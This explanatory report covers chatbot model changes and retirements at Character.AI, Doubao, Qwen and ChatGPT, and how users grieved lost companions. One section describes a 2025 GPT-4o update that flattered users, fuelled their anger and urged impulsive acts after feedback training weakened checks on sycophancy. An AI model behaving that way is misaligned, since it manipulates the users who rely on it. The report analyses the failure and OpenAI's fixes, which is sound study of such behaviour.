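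The characters kept the names and backstories users had written for them, but many users thought they were worse to talk to. They complained of repetitive replies, melodramatic description and poor memory, and said the model often just paraphrased what they had written. One user told 404 Media that the model felt "lobotomized", the word Replika users had used three years earlier, and that it narrated a character's actions without saying much. A Reddit post criticising the model got over a thousand upvotes, which shows real annoyance but is little evidence of how common the complaint was on an app with about 20 million users.

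By mid-May Character.AI was offering an experimental variant called PipSqueak 2 Yap, which had more dialogue and less narration and which users could select in the chat settings. The company described it as temporary and said it would put the best parts into the main model, according to a second report by PiunikaWeb (2026). Character.AI responded faster than Replika, which took about seven weeks. But Replika let its older customers return to the version they missed, whereas Character.AI gave its users a new model meant to sound more like what they wanted.

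The legacy period, about ten days for the styles kept longest, was also shorter than the notice teenagers had received. Safety doesn't seem to explain the hurry. 404 Media connected the new model with tighter limits on free use and more advertising, and saw all three as signs of how expensive the app was to run. A company short of money may not be able to keep several old models running for the people who like them, but it can still give those people more notice.

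### The sale, and a second loss for teenagers

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its blog post *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) warned that the platform would close if nobody made a suitable offer. It also told users how to export their data and linked to support resources, so they had some help with the transition before they knew whether the platform would close.

Legal costs contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy, but the company said in court filings that its business would have been unsustainable even without them, Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. There is therefore little support for seeing the bankruptcy as a result of harming children, as the company's critics might, or of banning them, as other companies might.

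On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for the app and would keep it running. Adults are to keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or any associated data, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

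This sensibly protects teenagers' privacy, which the states had asked the court to consider, by keeping their intimate conversations from a new owner. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions in October for any buyer of the platform and its data, and that a draft sale contract filed in November contained none of them.

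If their accounts aren't transferred when the app is sold, teenagers will presumably also lose what the phase-out had left them, Stories and their old conversations. The December announcement doesn't mention a separate warning for them or a deadline for saving their chats. Teenagers who haven't used the export tool by the time the sale closes may lose those chats.

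## What happened when Chinese chatbots withdrew user-made companions in July 2026?

In the summer of 2026, the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed user-made companions from their general-purpose assistants, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao. They kept the assistants running for other purposes. This case is closer to ChatGPT's than Replika's or Character.AI's is, because people were using a product sold for many tasks as a companion.

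The companies called these companions "agents", a word that in AI more often means a program that carries out tasks on its own. Doubao users could set an agent's identity, tone, expertise and way of speaking, and each agent kept its own memory of past chats, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026). Some agents were tutors or work assistants. Others imitated celebrities, game characters, dead relatives or former partners, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026).

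Nobody outside the companies knows how many people lost a companion. In May 2024, ByteDance's Doubao had 26 million monthly users and more than 8 million agents. By June 2026 it had 382 million monthly users, but ByteDance had not published a newer count of agents, and the company has never said how many were companions.

### What the Interim Measures cover

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and four other government bodies published the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services on 10 April 2026. The rules took effect on 15 July and apply to services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication to offer sustained emotional interaction to the public in China. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) notes that customer service, workplace assistants and educational tools are exempt only if they don't involve this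 kind of interaction. A general-purpose assistant can therefore come under the rules if it also serves as a companion.

*When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main articles of the rules. They bar companies from accommodating users excessively, which sounds much like sycophancy, and from inducing emotional dependence that damages users' real relationships. They also bar companies from offering virtual partners or relatives to minors, but not to adults.

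Companies must also:

- make clear that the user is talking to an AI, and remind users each time they pass two hours of continuous use
- show a prominent reminder when they detect over-reliance
- identify minors and provide a special mode for them, with controls for guardians
- let users copy and delete their chat histories
- announce the end of a service in advance, or promptly if advance notice is impossible
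- run working channels for complaints and appeals
- restrict or stop a service if they find a major safety risk

### Why the companies closed the agents

None of the articles that Yuan and colleagues summarise requires a company to remove user-made companions. Several companion apps kept running after 15 July with changes. Maoxiang, which ByteDance also owns, blocked some interactions for minors and added the two-hour reminders. Xingye reduced the number of agents available to minors and barred minors from the app between 10 pm and 6 am.

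The companies did not mention the rules in their explanations. ByteDance attributed Doubao's closure to a "product function adjustment". Alibaba's notice about humanlike and user-made agents cited "function upgrade and maintenance", according to 每日经济新闻's *突发！豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (2026).

Compliance is still probably the main reason for the withdrawals. ByteDance and Alibaba both set the final date for their agents as 15 July, the day the new rules took effect. In late June, the Shanghai branch of the internet regulator announced that it had removed more than 14,000 agents for breaking existing rules. It had also briefed nearly 100 platforms on the new rules. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) described Qwen's withdrawal as lasting until Alibaba could work out how to comply.

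Compliance would also be harder for a general-purpose assistant than for a companion app. Users can turn almost any agent into a companion, even one built as a tool, so the company would have to monitor a vast number of agents. Lawyers cited in 虎嗅网's *字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连* (2026) considered it very risky to run ordinary tools and emotional companions under one system of controls. They thought ByteDance's approach of putting companions in a separate app was the safest available.

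It was also not entirely clear whom the rules covered. The Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the Measures need clearer definitions and should separate the duties of direct and indirect providers. A company unsure of its responsibility for user-written characters has a reason to remove them all.

The companies may also have wanted to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects, internet commentator Liu Dingding suggested in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026). As with Luka after the Italian order, a regulator gave the companies a strong reason to act, and they chose a broader measure than the published rules required.

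### How much notice users had, and what they could keep

| | Yuanbao | Doubao | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to users | Date unclear | 3 July | 4 July |
| End of user-made agents | 30 June | 15 July | 10 July, with all other agents ending on 15 July |
| Old chats after the closure | No longer displayed | Viewable until 15 October | No access |
| Suggested ways to save chats | Copying, screenshots or share images | Screenshots or text exported by sharing | Copying, screenshots or chat export |
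| Standalone app offered | None reported | Maoxiang, for creating new agents | None reported |

Doubao's users had 12 days to say goodbye. Qwen's had six if Alibaba kept to its earlier date, but reports disagree about whether it did. Even 12 days was less than half the time Character.AI had given teenagers.

The new rules did little to help users. They set no minimum notice period, and their requirements to give notice and let users copy their chats applied only from 15 July. Yuanbao had already closed its agents by then, as had Qwen if it kept to its 10 July date.

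Reports also conflict over whether Doubao's users could export their chats. Ma and Zhang wrote that they could. The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone* concluded that users could not get the transcripts they wanted, although it also mentions text export. Doubao's notice is the best evidence, and IT之家 reported its contents on the evening ByteDance published it. In the notice, ByteDance advised users to back up important content by taking screenshots or exporting text through the share function.

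Users could export text, but only slowly. 虎嗅网 reported that they had to back up their chats by hand, message by message, and that some had tens of thousands of messages. One student told Bloomberg that she had exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages with a Doubao boyfriend. A RedNote user whose post Yuan and colleagues analysed said that Doubao had no export option at all, perhaps because users could not download a whole history at once.

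Qwen users seem to have had a better tool for saving their agents' data, but much less time to use it. Those who updated the app to version 6.12.9 or later could export conversations from the agent page and look up the settings of agents they had made (王, 2026, *豆包、千问均下线智能体功能*).

Some other claims about Doubao also went further than the notice. Ma and Zhang wrote that ByteDance would permanently delete the data on 15 October. ByteDance had said that after that date it would handle the data under its privacy policy and that users could no longer view or recover it in the app. Sixth Tone described the three months as a chance to "migrate" characters to Maoxiang, but the notice said only that users could create new agents there. Users could copy a character's description across by hand, but its memory did not transfer.

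Even a complete transcript would not have preserved the companion. When the October cutoff arrived, the Chinese technology site iFanr pointed out that a chat record preserves what a character said but not how it would answer next.

### Rebuilding a companion somewhere else

Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate in Kunming, had spent most of two years talking to a Doubao agent based on Scaramouche, a video game character, sometimes for more than five hours a day. She told Sixth Tone that the agent had pulled her out of self-doubt. She understood that ByteDance had business and regulatory reasons, but the blunt closure upset her, and she said it had effectively ended their relationship.

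Another woman had built an agent from her ex-boyfriend's background, habits of speech and voice recordings, and had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She told Sixth Tone that the chats had become addictive and made her cling to the past. She was overcome with grief when the agent closed. She tried Maoxiang, then paid for a new version on another platform, but neither felt the same. Her account supports the regulators' worry about dependence, but she also said she would gladly pay to have the agent back, which suggests that closing it did not end her dependence.

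Yuan and colleagues looked for such experiences on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. They sampled 120 of 1,556 relevant posts and analysed the 89 that were still online when they collected the discussions, along with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies. Users had asked their companions to summarise their own personalities and shared memories, taken the summaries to another service, and tested whether the new version could remember anything.

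Users who moved their companions to a new service had mixed results. One said that conversation still felt natural and that details from earlier chats were available. Another found that the new version no longer seemed aware of their shared past and referred to events that had never happened. A third said the loving words were still there but the warmth had gone. For one user, the companion's change in manner was like losing a lover for a second time. These changes are clear cases of identity discontinuity, even though the users had chosen the new service and tried to bring the old personality with them.

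Some people kept the original account and data untouched in case the agent came back. Like Replika's users in February 2023, they did not know whether the loss was final. Others considered running a model on their own machine, where no company could withdraw it. That takes equipment and skill, and one user who received advice to try it replied that they didn't own a computer.

The study shows the range of what people did but not how common each response was. It also has the least evidence about the period after the closures, because 14 of the 34 posts sampled from those weeks had disappeared.

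### What people posted before and after the shutdown

For *After the lights go out*, Ling and Zou (2026) collected 5,372 posts about the end of Doubao's agents, published between 15 June and 26 July on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. They then followed the 114 accounts that had posted between the announcement and the shutdown and again from 15 to 26 July.

For each account, they calculated what share of its posts before the shutdown used relational language, such as talk of companionship, farewell or shared history. They then examined whether accounts with a higher share went on to post more about six responses:

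| Response | Posts after the shutdown, out of 1,779 | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, allowing for earlier posts about the same response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving records | 290 | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Moving the character to another service | 199 | 1.19 | 1.08 (not significant) |
| Rebuilding the character | 45 | 1.56 | 1.51 |
| Using another service as a substitute | 16 | 1.29 | 1.27 |
| Continuing to use the agent | 13 | 0.80 (not significant) | 0.82 (not significant) |
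| Campaigning to keep or restore the service | 791 | 1.16 | 1.13 |

The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Each ratio in the table compares the odds that a later post mentioned the response between accounts whose shares of relational posts differed by 10 percentage points. A ratio of 1.51 means the odds were 51 percent higher for accounts with the larger share. If 3 percent of one account's later posts were about rebuilding a character, the model would predict about 4.5 percent for a similar account whose share of relational posts was 10 points higher.

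The last column matters because someone who was already posting about backups in early July would probably post about them again later. Once Ling and Zou allowed for this, the link with moving a character was no longer statistically significant. The links with saving records and rebuilding the character were the most reliable, holding up in every check on how much each account had posted. The link with substitutes disappeared when the researchers left out accounts with only one post in either period, and the link with campaigning disappeared when they left out the six busiest accounts.

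The exact sizes of these links are less certain. When Ling and Zou gave every account equal weight, the ratio for rebuilding fell from 1.51 to 1.30 and the ratio for saving records rose from 1.15 to 1.46. The results suggest that people who wrote about an agent as a companion later wrote more about saving its records and rebuilding it, but they don't reliably show which link was stronger.

The study has no usable baseline from before the announcement. Its search found only 51 posts from that period, and just three used relational language, so the study can't show whether people already thought of their agents as companions or began to write about them that way when they learned they would lose them.

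The study also covers only people who were actively posting in public. The 114 accounts averaged about 15 posts each between the announcement and the shutdown. Another 578 accounts posted in that period but not afterwards. They averaged fewer than two posts each, and their posts used relational language more often (35 percent compared with 26 percent). Some of the people who cared most may therefore have dropped out of the study when they stopped posting.

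The posts are an imperfect guide to what anyone felt or did. Ling and Zou counted reposts, quotations and news reports, and people who posted about backing up a chat may not have done it. The researchers' search terms included words about saving and moving characters, which probably made such posts look more common than they were.

### Arguments over whom to blame

Campaigning was by far the most common of the six responses and appeared in 44 percent of the tracked accounts' posts after the shutdown. On RedNote, users complained to customer service, contacted regulators and the media, organised boycotts and discussed legal claims. Some said they would have accepted identity checks or reasonable charges if they could have kept their companions.

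Users disagreed about who was responsible. One argued that if the new rules had forced Doubao to close its agents, they should have restricted Maoxiang too, and suspected ByteDance of pushing people towards Maoxiang. A commenter replied that Maoxiang had different safeguards and was meant more for role-play. Maoxiang's continued operation shows that companies could still offer some user-made companions, but not that Doubao could have kept its own at an acceptable cost.

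Some Doubao users called people who moved to Maoxiang traitors, and some urged others to give Maoxiang bad reviews to put pressure on ByteDance. Maoxiang's users objected that this would hurt people who had nothing to do with Doubao's decision and were attached to companions of their own.

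## How has OpenAI changed ChatGPT's tone since 2025?

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's tone at least a dozen times since April 2025. Most changes were small, and several corrected earlier ones. The strongest reactions concerned GPT-4o, the default model for most users until August 2025. OpenAI removed it that month, restored it for paying customers within days and removed it permanently in February 2026.

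### The update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. OpenAI later wrote that it had also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users had no notice of the change and could not go back to the previous version. The most they could do was ask ChatGPT to flatter them less through custom instructions, which are standing requests about how it should reply. OpenAI then rolled back the update without giving users a choice, and by about 29 April everyone had the earlier version again, including anyone who preferred the new one.

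OpenAI had combined the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback with changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

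OpenAI's testing missed the problem. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That result should not have reassured anyone, because both the trial and the training signal that had probably helped cause the problem relied on users' approval.

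The only warning came from experienced staff who chat with each new model before release. Some of them thought this one felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no test for what they had noticed. It released the update because the numbers were good, and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, it blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to let users choose from several default personalities. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, found that post "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer second one, which he compared to the report engineers write after an outage.

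In the second post, OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release and to consider letting volunteers try some updates first. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. The company admitted that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. Its researchers were working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the checks before a release.

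### GPT-5 arrives and GPT-4o disappears

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, so users had no transition period with both models. People knew that GPT-5 was coming, but not necessarily that GPT-4o would go. Willison, who follows the company closely, called the removal a big surprise. He quoted release notes dated the day of the launch, which listed GPT-4o among several models that OpenAI would retire "when GPT-5 launches".

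Users had some reason to expect GPT-4o to stay when GPT-5 arrived. When OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May 2025, it added the model to a menu and kept GPT-4o, although o3-pro replaced o1-pro the following month. In *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user claimed to have asked customer support, which confirmed in June that no existing model would be removed when GPT-5 arrived. Nobody has verified this, and a support agent may not have known the plan.

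Old conversations stayed in place, but GPT-5 now answered in them, even in chats that users had kept up with GPT-4o for months.

OpenAI began to reverse the decision the next day, 8 August, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, could choose to keep using GPT-4o. In the post, which Willison reproduced, Altman said OpenAI would "watch usage" in deciding how long to offer older models. He also said that GPT-5's router had broken for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". The first complaints were therefore partly about a fault unrelated to GPT-4o's personality.

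According to the forum user, GPT-4o at first returned for some accounts, often behind a setting for older models, and then vanished again on 9 August. Within about a week of the launch, it was back by default for all paying customers, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

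OpenAI reversed its change much faster than Luka reversed Replika's. Luka restored the old version for users who had joined before the change, whether or not they paid, but OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users. People who had used it on a free account would need to subscribe to get it back.

### A warmer model and a safety router

Altman also promised to give GPT-5 a personality warmer than its first one but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", Search Engine Journal reported. The qualifier "to most users" was needed because the users who had campaigned for GPT-4o evidently did not find it annoying. OpenAI also acknowledged that users needed more control over their own ChatGPT's personality.

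While OpenAI worked on ChatGPT's warmth, it also changed which model answered people in distress. OpenAI explained in a 3 October 2025 entry in its *Model Release Notes* that its router had been sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to slower reasoning models. With advice from mental health experts, it had now trained its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, to handle these messages equally well. The router would send them to GPT-5 Instant instead when the user had selected a non-reasoning model.

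Because GPT-4o was a non-reasoning model, ChatGPT could switch a subscriber with legacy access from GPT-4o to GPT-5 Instant when she wrote that she couldn't cope. OpenAI wanted the reply to be supportive as well as safe, and for someone in danger it may well have been better than GPT-4o's. But if she had chosen GPT-4o for comfort, the model changed just when she most wanted it. ChatGPT would tell her which model was active if she asked.

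In September 2026, OpenAI stopped automatically routing Plus and Pro subscribers from the fast model to a slower one, but said ChatGPT could still switch models for safety purposes.

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. A new section called "Respect real-world ties" discourages language that could add to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on ChatGPT, even if the user sees it as a companion. OpenAI put this section at the "root" level, which no one can override in a conversation, so although users could soon ask for more warmth, they could not have ChatGPT encourage them to depend on it.

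### Choosing a style

OpenAI made the next models warmer and gave users more settings. GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, introduced what the company called a warmer, more conversational tone, and GPT-5.2 Instant kept it in December. On 19 December, OpenAI added controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists to the existing base styles, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

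These settings went a long way towards the choice of personalities that OpenAI had promised after the April update. They also had an advantage over legacy access to GPT-4o, because OpenAI did not limit them to subscribers. But OpenAI kept adjusting the models to which they applied:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI changed in the default model |
|---|---|
| 22 January | More conversational and better at adapting its tone, through a new system prompt |
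| 10 February | More measured and grounded in tone |
| 3 March | Fewer caveats and overly declarative phrases, in the new GPT-5.3 Instant |
| 16 March | Fewer teasing endings such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 5 May | Shorter answers and fewer emojis and follow-up questions, in the new GPT-5.5 Instant |
| 28 May | More natural in everyday conversation, with fewer long or bullet-heavy replies |
| 24 June | Better at following a conversation over several messages and adapting when the user objects |

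OpenAI announced all of these changes, so it largely kept its promise to publicise subtle ones. But most of the announcements came on the day of the change, so users could find out why ChatGPT sounded different but had no time to prepare.

On 17 March 2026 OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT's "Nerdy" base style to "simplify options and improve response quality", and moved its users to the default personality. The disruption was small and other styles remained, but the people affected had all gone into the settings and picked a personality they liked.

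### Fifteen days' notice

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back earlier because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as generating creative ideas, and because they preferred its conversational style and warmth. It argued that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had since improved on these points and that users could now adjust the tone themselves. It also said that almost everyone had moved to GPT-5.2 and that retiring older models would let it focus on the ones most people used. It acknowledged that losing GPT-4o would frustrate some users.

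Fifteen days does not seem like "plenty of notice". Character.AI had given teenagers about four weeks. In November 2025, OpenAI had promised to keep GPT-5 Pro, an expensive model for difficult questions, for 90 days after its replacement arrived. According to CIO&Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5*, OpenAI had also assured users when it launched GPT-5.1 that they would have "ample space" to evaluate new models.

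OpenAI could reply that, apart from the gap in August, GPT-4o stayed available for 190 days after GPT-5 came out, more than twice as long as GPT-5 Pro's allowance. Altman had also made clear that the arrangement might not last. That is a fair defence of how long OpenAI offered legacy access, but it doesn't answer the complaint about notice, because subscribers had no end date until 29 January and could not tell whether they had weeks or years left.

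The deadline varied by customer. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement, but only inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions. Software developers could go on using GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, a paid service that lets other people's programs use the company's models. Someone who knew how to use the API could have rebuilt something like the old ChatGPT, but would have had to supply the memory and the app.

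Everyone else's conversations moved to a newer model, as in August. OpenAI suggested that people use the "Friendly" style and the warmth controls to recover some of what they had liked about GPT-4o. Three days before OpenAI removed GPT-4o, it made the default model's tone more measured. OpenAI described that change as fitting the tone to the conversation, but people looking to replace GPT-4o's warmth could reasonably have seen it as a change for the worse.

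### What 0.1 percent means in people

OpenAI supported its decision with one figure, writing that only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. The company didn't give the number of users or say whether the percentage was of everyone who opened ChatGPT on a given day or in a given week.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users. If the 0.1 percent is a share of weekly users, it amounts to about 800,000 people, plus another 100,000 for every 100 million users ChatGPT gained between then and January 2026.

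The words "each day" suggest that OpenAI meant daily users, which would make the number smaller. OpenAI did not publish a daily total with its claim, but if, for example, half of those 800 million weekly users opened ChatGPT on a typical day, 0.1 percent would be 400,000 people. A reasonable estimate is that hundreds of thousands of people chose GPT-4o on an average day.

The number of people who used GPT-4o over a week or a month was higher than the daily figure. Someone who talked to it every other night would be missing from half of the daily counts. If every user did the same, the total would be twice the daily figure.

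The percentage also looks small partly because most users could not choose GPT-4o, which had been available only to paying customers since August. If one user in 20 paid, which is again just an illustration, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose GPT-4o.

We can't tell from this how many people were attached to the model. Some of those who chose it were writing fiction or had prompts that worked well with it, and some people who were fond of it had probably stopped using it months earlier because they didn't want to pay. Research on the #Keep4o campaign gives a better idea of what its members felt they were losing, but not of how many others felt the same.

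Low use is a reason to retire a model, since each one takes money and staff time to keep running, but it is a weak reason to give users short notice. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire two more models because of their "limited usage" and gave users of one of them, o3, 90 days' notice.

### Retirement becomes routine

People who followed OpenAI's advice and moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 soon lost that model too. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, 26 days after it retired GPT-4o and 90 days after it released GPT-5.2. When it retired GPT-5.2 in June, the company said that models usually stay in ChatGPT for 90 days after a successor comes out.

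| Model | Announcement of its removal | Removal from ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first time | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o, second time | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 March 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 101 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | Late June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | About four weeks |
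| GPT-5.6 | By 24 November 2026 | 23 December 2026 (planned) | About four weeks |

The rule is an improvement on August 2025 because, when a new model arrives, subscribers can now guess roughly when the old one will go. It does little for people who don't pay. When GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as the default on 5 May, subscribers could keep the old model for three months, as Quartz (2026) also reported. Free users moved to the new one when it reached their accounts. OpenAI assured them in *GPT-5.5 Instant* that the new model's shorter replies kept "the warmth and personality that makes ChatGPT enjoyable to use".

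GPT-5.5 lasted less than six months. IT之家's *OpenAI GPT-5.5模型10月14日下线* (2026) reported on 16 September that OpenAI would remove it from every plan on 14 October. 新智元's *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026), a Chinese technology commentary, objected to the lack of legacy access after that date and compared the change to a forced relocation. Its claim that there was no buffer period was an exaggeration, since users had four weeks. Anger at a retirement is not always grief. Although the commentary's title means "Farewell forever, GPT-5.5", its complaints were mainly about programmers whose tools relied on the model and about newer models costing more to run.

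GPT-6 reached ChatGPT's ordinary Chat tab on 7 October for paying customers and began reaching free users a day later. Subscribers got a version called Sol and free users got one called Luna, so the two groups no longer shared a default model. GPT-6 also changed the form of replies. Depending on the question, it could answer with diagrams, calculators or small games, and it could begin a reply while still working on the rest.

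Late in November, OpenAI began replacing this with a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for the Chat tab. *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) reports that it is better at understanding images, following instructions and researching on the web. At about the same time, OpenAI set 23 December as the retirement date for GPT-5.6, which had arrived in July.

Users protested again when OpenAI announced GPT-5.6's retirement. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that fans of the model considered GPT-6.2 inferior and that users called the change painful. Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) describes complaints on X from people losing their favourite model. Neither report shows how common such feelings were, but both show that some users objected to losing a model other than GPT-4o, although OpenAI had presented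 the later models as improvements.

GPT-5.6 will have had its 90 days if the count starts on 22 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol for ChatGPT Work and Codex, its products for office tasks and programming. That was 92 days before the retirement date. People who use ChatGPT for conversation did not get GPT-6 until 7 October, so they have only 77 days to compare the two models.

A person who always used ChatGPT's default model would have gone from GPT-5.2 in February to GPT-6.2 by December, with at least three other defaults in between if she paid. ChatGPT's users now have a disruption every few months, though usually a milder one than the single disruption Replika's users had one February.

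### Teenagers, adults and custom GPTs

OpenAI has also begun to vary ChatGPT's personality by the user's age. In January 2026 it started using a model that predicts whether an account belongs to someone under 18, based on signals such as what times of day the person is active. Adults misclassified as under 18 can verify their age with a selfie.

In August OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which it applies automatically to every user it can detect is under 18. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that this version avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. Unlike Character.AI, OpenAI let teenagers keep chatting, but it removed the parts of the personality most likely to make ChatGPT seem like a partner or a friend with an inner life. For a teenager who relied on those parts, the change is closer to what happened to Replika's adult users than to Character.AI's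 ban.

Adults are still waiting for OpenAI to loosen ChatGPT's restrictions. In its notice about GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI wrote that it was making progress towards a version of ChatGPT for over-18s, based on "treating adults like adults". It had postponed the project several times by early September 2026 and had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). ChatGPT still restricted erotic content at that point. OpenAI's release notes for September and October list no launch.

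GPT-4o's users therefore lost the old model before OpenAI delivered part of what it had told them to expect. The company had not promised a date for it, and had a good reason to get age checks working first, as the Italian case against Replika shows. But OpenAI was also free to choose when to retire GPT-4o, and could have waited.

The next disruption may affect people who built their own companions. On 11 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it plans to retire custom GPTs, ChatGPT's closest equivalent to the user-made agents that Doubao and Qwen withdrew in July. It has not set a general retirement date, and existing custom GPTs will work until then. OpenAI intends to let users move them to plugins, which can hold reusable instructions and connect to other apps. It advises people to list the custom GPTs they rely on and test the new versions when they become available. This is already more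 warning than Doubao's users had. The instructions that describe a character should survive the move, but its replies will still come from whichever model OpenAI is running at the time.

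## Why can a change of tone feel like losing someone?

The same update can leave one user grieving, another irritated and a third indifferent, so part of the explanation must lie in what each user believes about the chatbot and the change. Researchers have proposed that users mourn a companion they regard as a person, that they suffer because they can't tell whether it is gone for good, and that they resent losing a choice. A simpler possibility is that the new model is worse company. Each idea has some support, but most of the evidence comes from public posts, which show what people say after a change more reliably than why they feel that way.

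### The user, the companion and the company

The broadest study of these reactions is *“Death” of a Chatbot*, by Rachel Poonsiriwong and two colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. In January 2026, they collected 307,717 posts, excluding deleted or empty ones, from five Reddit forums about chatbots and AI relationships. A language model picked out 86,551 that might describe a relationship with a chatbot ending or changing, including endings that users chose. The researchers read about 800 posts closely, continuing until they found no new kinds of reaction.

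The 86,551 is not a count of losses, because in a trial on 500 posts, 27 of the 68 that the language model flagged were about something else. About five in six of the usable posts came from the Character.AI forum. The study can show which reactions exist and which tend to occur together, but not how common each is among users in general.

Many of the people posting distinguished between themselves, the companion, and the company with its technology. One described the companion as someone who had moved to Kindroid, another chatbot service: "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." Some also distinguished their companion from the underlying model and blamed the model for generic replies, much as Replika users had blamed Luka for "nanny messages".

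When a company changes a model's tone, it is adjusting its own product, but a user who thinks in this three-part way believes that the companion still exists and that the company is interfering with it. One user wrote that a Claude upgrade had "possessed" a companion, and others described companions as "trapped behind the Safety Layer". These users often asked for ways around the restrictions. This is awkward for a company trying to protect them, because a filter triggered at a dangerous moment can look to them like an attack on a friend.

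A small minority saw the companion and the model as the same thing. One user had an "AI family" in GPT-4o and concluded that under GPT-5 its members would keep their memories but would no longer be the same beings. People who thought this way tended to accept the change rather than try to rescue the companion.

### Which beliefs go with grief

Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that reactions varied with how human the companion seemed to the user, whether the loss seemed final, and who or what the user thought had caused it.

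| What the user seemed to believe | What tended to go with it |
|---|---|
| The chatbot is someone, with a name and a "he" or "she" | Grief and heartbreak |
| The chatbot is a tool | Annoyance at poor service |
| The change can be undone | Requests for help and repeated attempts at repair |
| The change is final | Looking back, acceptance and moving on |
| The company caused the change | Attempts to free a companion who is still intact |
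| The companion itself changed | Mourning, with few attempts at repair |
| The user ended the relationship | A greater sense of closure |

The link between seeing a chatbot as a person and grieving for it is plausible but hard to interpret. The researchers judged both from the wording of the same post, and someone who is heartbroken may be more likely to write "she" than "it". They looked for exceptions, such as people who rarely described the chatbot as a person but were very upset. Even so, a single post can't show whether thinking of a chatbot as a person came before the distress or grew with it.

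Their most useful finding is that people who thought a loss was reversible often got caught in repeated attempts to undo it. One user kept loading archives of old conversations into a chatbot, knowing that "she will glitch, and die again", and described this as an addiction. Such users always have something else to try, and partial success can make it as hard to stop as failure does. Travis Butterworth had a similar experience when he kept seeing glimpses of the old Lily Rose in his altered Replika.

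The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks. People who think a change can be fixed post asking for help, which makes their belief easy to see, while people who have accepted a loss may post a farewell or nothing at all. The researchers acknowledge that a post's purpose affected what they could infer from it, and they did not follow individuals over time. Their summary table also lists repeated attempts at repair under all seven patterns they describe, including one in which users saw the loss as a permanent death. The study therefore doesn't show that believing a change can be reversed keeps people from moving on, or that a clear ending would have helped them do so sooner.

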